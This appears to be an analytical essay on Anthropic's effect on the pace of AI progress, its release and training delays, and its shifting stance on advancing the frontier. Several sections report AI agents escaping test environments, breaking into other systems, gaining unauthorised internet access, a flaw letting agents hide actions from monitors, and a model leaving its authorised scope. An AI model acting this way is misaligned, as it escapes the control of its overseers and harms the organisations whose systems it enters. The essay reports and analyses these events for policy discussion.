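A pace one and a half times as fast would still be dramatic if it continued for years, but Anthropic's existence accounts for only part of that speedup. Without Claude, programmers would use the next best tool, which would probably be a few months behind. If having Claude instead of that tool makes everyone in AI research 2 percent faster, it saves about three weeks over three years. A 10 percent advantage would save more than three months. Nobody has published a good measurement of this advantage, and it could easily be the largest part of Anthropic's acceleration or a negligible one.

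Self-improvement would not turn a small head start into a huge acceleration, because it can widen the gap in ability without widening the gap in time. Suppose the field reaches today's level of AI three weeks early and then develops exactly as it would have done. It reaches every later level three weeks early as well. If AI is improving very fast by then, three weeks may separate a useful assistant from a system nobody can control, so a developer three weeks ahead of a rival could have an enormous advantage. But the world would still get that system only three weeks sooner, and perhaps less, since some of what AI needs, such as new power stations, would not be ready any earlier.

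The effect of a lasting increase in speed does grow over time. If a developer's tools make everyone a little faster every year, its total acceleration of AI progress grows for as long as those tools are better than the alternatives. It also grows if the developer's presence makes its rivals spend more every year. An estimate based on record-setting models may therefore be fairly accurate for 2024, when Anthropic's effect depended mostly on who released what and when, but too low for a period in which its products do a large share of the research.

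### Weeks against months

The last column below applies the accounting rule to each estimate, again using the invented figure of 2 percentage points of risk for each year lost.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Added risk, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's RLHF and language model work | A few days | About 0.02 |
| ChatGPT's release (Christiano) | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Anthropic's gap over the best rival model | 0 to 10 weeks | 0 to 0.4 |
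| Wait until another developer passed Anthropic, counted up to 1 September 2026 | 0 to 12 weeks | 0 to 0.5 |
| A fifth developer in the patent race | 0 to 7.8 months | 0 to 1.3 |

The first two rows concern work at OpenAI and are included for scale. The rows about Anthropic's models are well below 7.5 months, the point at which joining stopped being worthwhile in the main example. Only the patent race exceeds that threshold, and only when the newcomer brings all its own resources and makes everyone else work harder. If the example's other assumptions are right, a 25 percent chance of winning and a 5-point difference in risk, then acceleration was probably not a good enough reason for Anthropic to stay out.

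But those assumptions were generous. For a similar American rival or an authoritarian state, the break-evens are shorter, at six to ten weeks, and the estimates from Anthropic's releases fall both above and below them. And if rivals cut corners to keep up, joining the race can do harm even if it doesn't speed up AI progress. Better measurements of acceleration would therefore help less than better measurements of how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how they respond to it.

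The harm of losing a week has also changed. In 2018, Christiano didn't think a week was a great loss, because so few people were doing anything about the risk. Amodei now thinks that another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, which would make each week much more valuable. He also described a six-week delay to one of Anthropic's own training runs as very substantial. If six weeks matters that much to Anthropic, then it would also matter if Anthropic's presence left everyone else with six weeks less to prepare.

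## Do leading developers spend their lead on caution?

A lead gives a careful developer extra time, but it protects people only if the developer spends some of that time on caution. Suppose a company is three months ahead and finishes a model that could help people hack into hospitals. If it spends two of those months repairing the model and warning the hospitals, its lead has made them safer. If it instead sells the model at once and starts on the next, the hospitals are no safer than if a careless company had been ahead.

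The size of a company's lead also limits how cautious it can be. Leads are a few months at most, so no American developer could stay in front if it alone took the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead over China could last. So a developer acting alone can gain weeks or months at best.

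### Three kinds of restraint

A developer can keep a finished model from its customers, restrict what its own staff do with it, or postpone training the next one. People often call all three a pause, but they slow different things.

Delaying release protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, and gives likely victims time to prepare. It doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, because the company still has the model and continues its research. A delay may also preserve a national lead, since Chinese developers would have older models to learn from if American companies held theirs back for longer. The article puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. But a release delay doesn't protect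 against a model that breaks out during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Limiting internal use of a new model slows research that relies on it and gives people time to study the model. In November 2026 Anthropic began a trial of such a limit. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Staff can still use the model for safety and security research once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

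Pausing training delays the next model and any danger it would bring, but researchers can keep working during the pause. When Anthropic moved its next pretraining run, the long first stage of training, from November to January, it continued its smaller research projects. A team that spends six extra weeks planning may start with better methods and make up part of the delay.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much the two November measures would slow that progress. In the model, the six-week training delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or at most half a day per week of delay. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. If the company kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks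 and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model, whereas the training delay happens once. The model is speculative and its estimates have wide ranges of uncertainty, but the comparison between the two measures is plausible.

No developer loses its place when a restraint binds all of them. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. A company that waits alone gives up part of its lead and delays the milestones by much less.

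### The Mythos delay

Anthropic's most substantial claim to have given up a lead concerns its Mythos-class models. It had the first one in February 2026 but initially offered the models only to selected partners working on cyber defence. It made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that it would have been "much more economically rational" to release the model to everyone. He thought Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and listed this as one of nine costly choices. In return, he said, many companies secured their systems before models with such abilities became widely available.

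Alberto (2026) gives a less flattering account in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. Shortly before the general release, he wrote that Anthropic planned to go ahead "now that OpenAI has better public models". He added that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking abilities, in the normal way, with no known security problems so far. If he is right, Anthropic held the model back only until a competitor sold something comparable.

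The dates alone can't show whether the new safeguards or OpenAI's release led Anthropic to release its own model. Anthropic could have been the only company selling a model that good until OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Anthropic then waited nearly seven more weeks to release Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. A company that was only waiting for a rival to catch up could have released sooner, though preparing a product for millions of users also takes weeks.

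GPT-5.5's uneventful release doesn't show that the delay was pointless either. A few weeks without a known disaster is weak evidence, and Anthropic's partners had by then had time to repair some of their software. But the delay gave only imperfect, temporary protection. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April. Constantin (2026) notes in *I take responsibility* that by October Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

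"Lead" in Amodei's claim probably means a commercial lead. Holding back a finished model doesn't make it less capable, so if the frontier includes unreleased models, Anthropic was as far ahead in March as it would have been with Mythos on sale. It gave up a period as the only seller of the best model. That is a serious loss for a company that depends on new models for its revenue, although it had released one, Claude Opus 4.6, in February. Amodei was more exact in his November essay, where he wrote that Anthropic had at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

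Amodei's October account covers only customers and partners, but the pace of AI depends more on whether Anthropic's own staff kept using the withheld models. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating "a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves" and that this was speeding up its work. By its own measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent by the end of the summer. Anthropic is unlikely to have done all this without its best models, so staff probably used Mythos-class models for at least some of it during the delay, though nobody has published a record of this.

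If they did, the delay may have cost Anthropic sales while helping it build its next model, because chips that would have served customers could be used for experiments instead. The public was safer from hackers in those months, but researchers elsewhere gained no extra time to prepare for Anthropic's next model.

Anthropic also published the model's test scores while withholding it. Alberto argues that withholding a model and publicizing it are separate choices, and that doing both brought the company credit for restraint and a commercial advantage. The publicity also showed every rival what was now possible. If rumours of an unreleased chatbot hurried OpenAI in 2022, when Anthropic was holding back its first Claude, published scores could have hurried rivals in 2026. Anthropic could have warned governments and software companies without publishing the scores, though perhaps less convincingly.

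### Before and after an incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

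OpenAI went further in September, when it paused both training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that both resumed on 1 October. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired these flaws before it resumed training.

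This is good evidence that even a short pause can be useful, since the company had been training its most capable models on systems with those flaws. It doesn't show that 11 days was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

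Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The tests seem to have worked, since OpenAI found the problem before release. But by late November OpenAI had already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz called the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

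| Case in 2026 | What the company held back | Did an incident prompt it? | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos-class models | No | Ended in June |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Yes | Ended by 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | It followed incidents | The training suspension was to last several weeks |
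| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Yes | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No, internal tests | Cancelled, with a successor on sale |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of some new models | None named | Waiting for better safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | The next pretraining run | No, according to Amodei | Until January at the earliest |

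Restraint before harm is better evidence for the racing argument than restraint after it. Any company might stop when its agents have just broken into somebody's systems, because customers, prosecutors and its own engineers all want it to. Cook and Rasmussen saw hospitals react to accidents in the same way. A careful leader is supposed to slow down without an accident to prompt it, so the Mythos delay and the November training delay are stronger evidence than the August and September pauses, though the summer's incidents surely made the November decision easier.

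Anthropic has also limited internal use at least once. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The statement doesn't include the model's name or the length of the delay, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up.

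### Releases and spending after the calls to slow down

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that these releases continued even though Amodei said he had paused general release of new frontier models. Both can be true if the pause covers models newer than these, but a pause that begins shortly after a release has little effect until the next release would have been due.

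Spending didn't fall noticeably either. Calvin had criticized Anthropic for signing deals for $500 billion of computing power, setting up a team to design its own chips, and spending heavily to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. That fairly answers a charge of hypocrisy about timing. But the deals remained in force, and a company paying for that much computing power will find it expensive to leave any idle. On 19 November, Anthropic raised another $81 billion by selling shares, the largest such sale on record.

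ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the training delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

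Anthropic's staffing changes may matter more than its six-week delay. Mynavi News reported that the company had moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. This shifts effort from speed to safety, and unlike the delay, it doesn't have to end on a particular date.

Outsiders can't yet check most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The writer still believes the company postponed something, because its prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The 14-day wait is even harder to verify, since Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research.

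annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a partial solution. A developer would give an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The auditor could then date the start of the wait without relying on the developer's word. METR's team at Anthropic might be able to do something similar, since it already has broad access to the company's internal systems.

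### How large a loss would a leader accept?

The 2026 cases show that both companies will accept delays of weeks, and that Anthropic accepted a delay of about four months to a product. That counts against the cynical view that competitive pressure always overrides caution. Amodei's critics can reply that the delays did the companies little harm. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day he announced the training delay, so investors evidently weren't alarmed, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

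Developers' motives are harder to establish than dates. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices, but thinks that other legitimate considerations, which the public couldn't see, sometimes left it little choice. A shortage of chips, for instance, would also have been a reason to offer a very large model to only a few customers. The record is also selective, because companies announce postponed launches but rarely disclose that they shortened tests.

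No developer in these cases chose to fall clearly behind. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. A company that believes this will give up part of its lead, but it has a reason to stop waiting before it loses the rest, even if its safety work is unfinished. Anthropic came closest to giving up its whole lead during the seven weeks when it withheld Mythos-class models while OpenAI sold a comparable one.

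January may provide a better test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone the training run again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. In late November its best model was roughly level with OpenAI's, so it has little or no lead left. If a rival releases a clearly better model over the winter and Anthropic still waits, that would be stronger evidence that it is willing to fall behind than anything it did in 2026.

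## How has Anthropic's position on advancing the frontier changed?

Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who helped fund Anthropic early on, understood from Amodei that the company was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. By October 2026, Amodei was writing that his strategy worked far better if Anthropic was at the frontier. If Anthropic does wait this winter while a rival sells a clearly better model, it will be doing what some of its early supporters thought it had promised.

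Whether this is a reversal depends partly on what "advancing the frontier" means. The frontier includes unreleased models, so launching one doesn't move it. But a launch shows rivals what is possible and gives their customers something to ask for, so it can still make the next model arrive sooner.

The evidence is also uneven. Anthropic's published statements are easy to check but mostly vague. Its private assurances are known only from people's recollections, though they were more definite, at least as recalled. Its releases are public, but a company may have several reasons for each one.

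### Near the front without racing

In 2022, Amodei described the early position on a Future of Life Institute podcast. He thought Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organizations' models, and that it shouldn't stir up excitement about the latest advances. It should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". This was more an outlook than a rule. It was incompatible with a huge leap, but not with building a model slightly better than everyone else's.

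That summer Anthropic withheld Claude, which was stricter than the position in the interview required. According to TIME, this probably cost the company billions of dollars. In 2024 Amodei said he suspected the decision had been right, but that this was "not totally clear-cut". By then many people in AI safety saw it as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money, so he had a reason to present it favorably, and the doubt he expressed makes his answer more believable.

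In March 2023, much closer to the decision, Anthropic had given a slightly different reason, which was that it had wanted to use Claude for safety research first. This doesn't conflict with what Amodei told TIME, since a company can want to do research and also to avoid starting a race. But the 2023 statement also implies that others had to nearly catch up before Anthropic would release Claude. Anthropic was explaining one decision and didn't promise to apply that condition again.

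The same statement contains the closest thing to a written promise. In it, Anthropic explained that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This falls short of a promise, and it concerns research papers rather than products. But a reader could fairly expect the company to hold back on products for the same reason, since a chatbot that beats all the others can push rivals to move faster at least as much as a paper can, as ChatGPT had just shown. On launches, Anthropic wrote only that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which rules out very little.

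Anthropic also described when it would want AI progress to stop. If making AI safe turned out to be impossible, its role would be to sound the alarm. If the problem was almost that hard, the company might put its effort into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". Because the signs of such a world could be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic thought it should act as though it might be in one until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. Speeding up AI does the most harm in those worlds, so a company that applied this standard strictly would have been very reluctant to take the lead.

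Anthropic's message to investors was different. In April 2023, a month after that statement, the press reported on a fundraising document in which the company predicted that whoever trained "the best 2025/26 models" would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Although this is literally a forecast about the industry, a company that makes such a forecast while raising money usually intends to be one of the leaders.

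Amodei gave a public explanation later that year in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thought Anthropic had been "relatively responsible" because it hadn't caused the big acceleration around the turn of the year. After that, he said, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". His claim about the acceleration is mostly fair, although rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot may have hurried OpenAI. The interview is the closest he came in those years to announcing a change of plan, since he described Anthropic as holding back only while a race could still be avoided.

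### What Moskovitz and Gwern remembered

Amodei went further in private, according to two people who talked with him. Moskovitz recalled a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The date of that conversation is unclear, and Moskovitz's comment about it has since disappeared, though others had read and repeated it.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI whom many researchers read, gave a fuller account in 2024 of a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT. He came away believing that Anthropic would:

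- invest heavily in scaling;
- build models at the frontier, or beyond it, for safety research;
- sell access only to second-best models;
- wait for somebody else to raise the public standard before catching up.

This would keep the company relevant without speeding up the race. Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude fit the policy. Claude 2 could read much longer documents than its competitors, but it was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

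Both recollections concern what Anthropic would release. Neither rules out training the best model in the world, and in Gwern's version Anthropic was expected to do so. The common complaint that Anthropic promised not to push the frontier is therefore broader than anything either man reported. The assurance was firmer in Moskovitz's version, since he remembered a commitment, while Gwern described a policy, which a company may change. But Moskovitz's version also depends on the word "meaningfully", and as far as anyone has reported, nobody agreed on how to measure that.

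This evidence is decent but not strong. Two people came away from separate conversations with Amodei with similar beliefs, and others in AI safety got the same impression from senior staff. But Gwern spoke up because Moskovitz already had, and after a dispute had begun, when people's memories tend to become more definite in ways that fit the dispute. Nobody has produced an email or notes.

Their account is also hard to reconcile with the fundraising document. A company that told investors it would soon be uncatchable and told supporters it would avoid any real lead seems to have misled one group or the other. Gwern saw no contradiction, because he thought a developer could be far ahead without selling its best model. It could hold improvements in reserve, and any rival that spent billions to catch up would have to expect the leader to release them or cut its prices. He said the chipmakers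 Intel and AMD were dangerous to challenge for the same reason.

Others replied that no investor would give billions to a company that planned to sell inferior products. Gwern pointed out that stranger pitches had worked. He seems to have had OpenAI in mind, which told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Another suggestion was that "anyone" in the document meant new entrants and not OpenAI, but few investors would have read it that way. Gwern's reconciliation is possible, though it requires an unusually patient company. A simpler explanation is that the conversation took place before ChatGPT and the document came after it.

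The policy he described depends on some other developer being willing to raise the public standard first. If every leading company adopted it, none would ever release a better model than the best one already on sale. Some critics of the industry would welcome that, but the policy suits a careful company following a less careful one and isn't a plan for leading by example.

### Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3, announcing that it "sets new industry benchmarks" and that its largest model, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. The company said it planned frequent updates and didn't think model intelligence was anywhere near its limits. People who had believed in a policy of restraint objected at once. One argued that either Claude 3 didn't outperform its peers and the announcement was misleading, or it did and Anthropic had misled the people who thought it wouldn't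 release such a model.

Defenders replied that Claude 3 barely passed GPT-4. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 more than a year earlier, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version of GPT-4 scored better than the one in its comparison. The differences were small except on a set of graduate-level science questions, where Claude 3 did impressively well. One defender had written that Claude 3 didn't substantially advance the frontier. After using it for his own work for a full day, he still held that view, but added that it did advance the frontier "at least a little", because it was better at programming and mathematics than its scores suggested.

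Epoch AI's index mostly supports him, since it gave Claude 3 Opus a lead of only about three weeks. A lead that short is arguably consistent with a promise not to advance the frontier "meaningfully".

But when someone asked Anthropic directly, it didn't use the defence that Claude 3 had changed little. According to that person, the company said that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it at launch. If so, that defence came from outsiders, and Anthropic saw no need for one.

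Anthropic's staff gave varying accounts. One researcher wrote that when he was deciding whether to join, he never got the impression that the company would stay behind the best models. He understood that it would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities in order to do safety research. Other employees told a critic at a social event that there had never been an explicit commitment to hold back, but that doing so might have been a real priority a couple of years earlier. These accounts are roughly what one would expect if holding back was an intention that nobody wrote down.

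If Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier meaningfully, the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months later, in June 2024, is much harder to reconcile with that commitment than the release of Claude 3 Opus, though it attracted less argument. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead on the same index was four times as large as Opus's had been. Anthropic also reported that it solved 64 percent of the problems on an internal programming test, compared with 38 percent for Opus.

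Under Gwern's version, waiting until another developer passed each model on the index would have delayed Claude 3 Opus by an estimated 40 days and Claude Fable 5, in 2026, by at least 84, which is nearly half of the six months in which a model earns most of its money. This estimate assumes that rivals would have kept to the same dates, but they might have taken longer without Claude to chase. The policy would have caused little delay while the company was behind its rivals and much more once it caught up. Such a promise is only tested then, so the compliance of Claude 1 and Claude 2 is weak evidence of commitment to it.

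### A plan that lapsed

Some of this history is reasonably settled. Anthropic published no promise before 2024 to stay behind the frontier, or not to pass it. Several people close to the company still believed it had made one, and at least two of them got that belief from Amodei. Anthropic advertised Claude 3 as the leading model when it came out, and later denied having any policy against releasing one.

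Nobody outside those conversations knows what words Amodei used. He may have described a plan that his listeners took for a promise, or made a promise and later changed his mind. It is also possible, as some critics suspect, that he chose his words to reassure an important supporter without binding the company.

The most natural explanation is that Anthropic did intend to hold back in 2022, dropped that plan after ChatGPT came out, and never told the people who were relying on it. This fits the withheld model, the condition for release in the 2023 statement, Gwern's memory, the interview with Patel and staff members' partial memories. It also explains why the fundraising document differs so much from what Gwern had heard six months earlier. It doesn't explain why Moskovitz used the word "commitment", unless he understood Amodei to be promising more than Amodei meant.

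On that reading, Anthropic could defend changing its plan but not keeping quiet about the change. If it had held back to avoid starting a race, it had less reason to do so once Google and Microsoft were in one. But people had taken jobs, given money and offered help partly because they thought Anthropic was different in this respect. Gwern had been sharing ideas with the company, and when asked whether the news changed that, he said he would probably stop for a while. An organization that benefits from an impression has some duty to correct it when it stops being true, even if the organization never put it in writing.

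By then Anthropic had also adopted another kind of restraint. In March 2023 it had planned to commit publicly to developing more capable models only if they met safety standards, and these commitments became the Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The researcher who denied hearing of the old policy thought this had made the strategy clearer, because Anthropic would now scale and release whatever its own safeguards could handle, regardless of where other companies' models stood. Critics answered that they had read the new policy as an addition to the old restraint, and that nothing in it indicated that the old restraint had ended. The text allowed both readings, so Anthropic should have been clearer.

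### Slowing down, but not alone

By 2026 Anthropic was usually at or near the frontier, and the question was whether it would slow down. In February it dropped the pledge to pause from its scaling policy. In June it argued in *When AI builds itself* that slowing the automation of AI research would be good, but that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to those who continued.

The experience of 2022 probably influenced that judgement, but Anthropic was far less prominent then. If its example is as powerful as Amodei believes, a pause by Anthropic should influence rivals much more than it would have in 2022. The company can reply that rivals copy what helps them recruit and sell, and that stopping does neither. That is a fair answer, but it implies that the race to the top is least effective at spreading the practice Amodei was about to ask for.

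In September, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models, though this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Developers would have to do most of the slowing jointly, so that they would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The embedded evaluators were the only step that Anthropic would take by itself. He also wrote that the use of AI to build its successors could outpace people's ability to control it, and should go ahead very carefully "if at all".

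The call for restraint was new in Amodei's writing, but it did not change the company's competitive position. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* discussed it alongside the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, which followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. One would expect this from a company that wants everyone to slow down but won't go first. It isn't hypocritical, since a country can argue for disarmament treaties and keep its army until the others sign. But the call alone is poor evidence of what Anthropic would give up.

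The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" came soon afterwards. Calvin listed it among nine complaints in October, dated it to after the White House Accord, and attributed it to the company without naming a speaker. The accord's six signatories had just agreed to be more careful. It would be odd for a company that believes only the leader can do safety to sign such an agreement with five others, since at most one of the six could be in first place.

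In his reply to Calvin, Amodei stood by the idea behind the comment. He wrote that much of what Calvin criticized followed from a theory of change the company had held "for many years", and that he had "learned repeatedly" that the forces it relies on work far better at the frontier. He gave no examples, and the best-known case of rivals copying Anthropic, the spread of safety policies after September 2023, happened while Anthropic was behind the frontier.

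The claim of continuity is partly right. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that competing in the market could start a race to the top, and that he wanted to "pull the ecosystem in a direction where everyone can be the good guy". But in 2022 he had said that safety research required staying close to the best models, and by 2026 his main reason was influence over competitors. A company can still do the research from slightly behind the frontier, but by his account influence grows with every step forward, so a company seeking it has no natural place to stop.

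### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its share prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so statements about plans in a prospectus deserve some weight. But lawyers list as many risks as they can, because a company is safer if it has warned investors about a problem that later occurs. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

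*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed Amodei's personal reputation as a risk in its S-1 filing and warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. According to CBS News, the company acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

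Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic won't pace the frontier by itself. He thinks the company will admit embedded evaluators but considers the other measures worthless unless the whole industry joins in. Yet he reads its business plan as depending on AI that improves itself.

This looks bad next to the September essay. Within six weeks, the same company described self-improving AI to the public as something to pursue very carefully if at all, and to investors as something it couldn't risk missing. The two positions are partly compatible. A company can automate most of its research while people still direct the work, and Amodei's later proposal was for limits on *full* self-improvement. Investors are also entitled to know what happens if a rival develops self-improving AI first. But an Anthropic employee deciding whether to speed up the automation of research would draw opposite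 conclusions from the two documents.

The filing also shows how much Anthropic now needs the best models. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that the company in effect put its opportunity at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of all the world's knowledge work in 2025. Anthropic could perhaps win a decent share of that by selling second-best models at a low price, but it would then have trouble paying for its chips. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, well above the minimum that other accounts give.

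Some of that money goes to a competitor. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quoted Anthropic's agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the successor to Musk's xAI, under a deal that runs into 2029. The payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. If the purpose of racing is to keep less careful developers from winning, paying another contender about $37 billion a year is awkward. But SpaceXAI can't use chips that are running Claude to train its own next model. Whether the deal helps or hurts SpaceXAI as a competitor depends on whether it needs the money or the chips more.

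Anthropic said in its prospectus that its approach differs from a typical company's, and this is true of who controls it. Mowshowitz found that the founders will largely keep control through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no stock and which TIME said in 2024 would elect three of the five directors. The founders' control gives Anthropic some protection from shareholders who want it to go faster. It also means that the founders largely decide the company's position on advancing the frontier, and nobody is well placed to hold them to an earlier one.

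### The admission of November 2026

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, because it can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He called this a real tension and said Anthropic had tried to manage it for six years, "surely" imperfectly and with many mistakes. He still thought the company's record justified the strategy overall.

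In 2023 Anthropic had acknowledged a milder trade-off. It worried that its safety research might speed up the *deployment* of dangerous technology, and wrote that it must make every effort to avoid this. In November 2026 Amodei accepted that the acceleration happens, and treated it as a known drawback of a strategy he considers worthwhile rather than an outcome the company should try to prevent. This position is more candid than the earlier one, but also less demanding, because a company that only has to weigh acceleration against other considerations can nearly always find one in its favor.

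Amodei deserves credit for this admission because he had little to gain from it. His company was selling shares that month, and its critics could quote the sentence for years. But he didn't quantify it. If leading makes Anthropic's example a little stronger but speeds up the field a lot, the strategy fails on his own terms, and readers can't tell from the essay whether it does. He also doesn't say at what point he would consider the lead no longer worth keeping. Deciding how close to the front Anthropic should be requires at least a rough idea of both effects.

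The essay came with actions: the six-week training delay, the 14-day limit on internal use and the staff moves, all of which Anthropic undertook alone. This qualifies what Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus less than a month earlier, though the steps are small enough that both he and Amodei can claim to be right. They postpone the next model without giving up the aim of having the best one. Amodei also proposed a law with five parts:

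- requirements to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full self-improvement;
- a slower pace at the frontier.

A law would remove the tension he describes, because nobody loses a lead by obeying a rule that binds everyone.

He still rejects a complete halt. Stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", he wrote, because authoritarian states must not get there first, because the benefits are great, and because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, it would stop. This resembles the 2023 promise to help halt progress if safety proved nearly impossible, but it fits oddly with the racing argument. According to the June 2026 reasoning, a company that stops alone mostly gives its place to others, and that would be just as true if AI couldn't be made safe.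 Anthropic would then be stopping to avoid doing the harm itself, or in the hope that its refusal would alarm everyone else. Those are respectable reasons, but people who think Anthropic should stop now can give them too.

Amodei writes that the theory of change "remains the same today", and the idea of leading by example has lasted since at least 2024. But his practical advice has changed twice. In 2022 it was to stay near the front and avoid starting a race. After ChatGPT it was to keep up and, if possible, lead, and since September 2026 it has been to slow down together while staying in front. He announced the second change in two long essays, but supporters had to infer the first from a product launch.

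| Date | Position | Source | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stay reasonably close to the best models without racing ahead | Amodei, on a podcast | Public statement |
| Summer 2022 | Keep Claude back, partly to avoid a race | TIME | Conduct, with reasons given in 2024 |
| October 2022 | Build at the frontier but sell only second-best models | Gwern | Private talk, recalled in 2024 |
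| Date unclear | Don't meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch | Moskovitz | Private assurance, as he recalled it |
| March 2023 | No wish to speed up progress in capabilities | Anthropic | Published text |
| April 2023 | Whoever trains the best models of 2025 and 2026 will be uncatchable | Fundraising document | Private text that reached the press |
| 2023 | Stay on the frontier now that others have sped up | Amodei, interviewed by Patel | Public statement |
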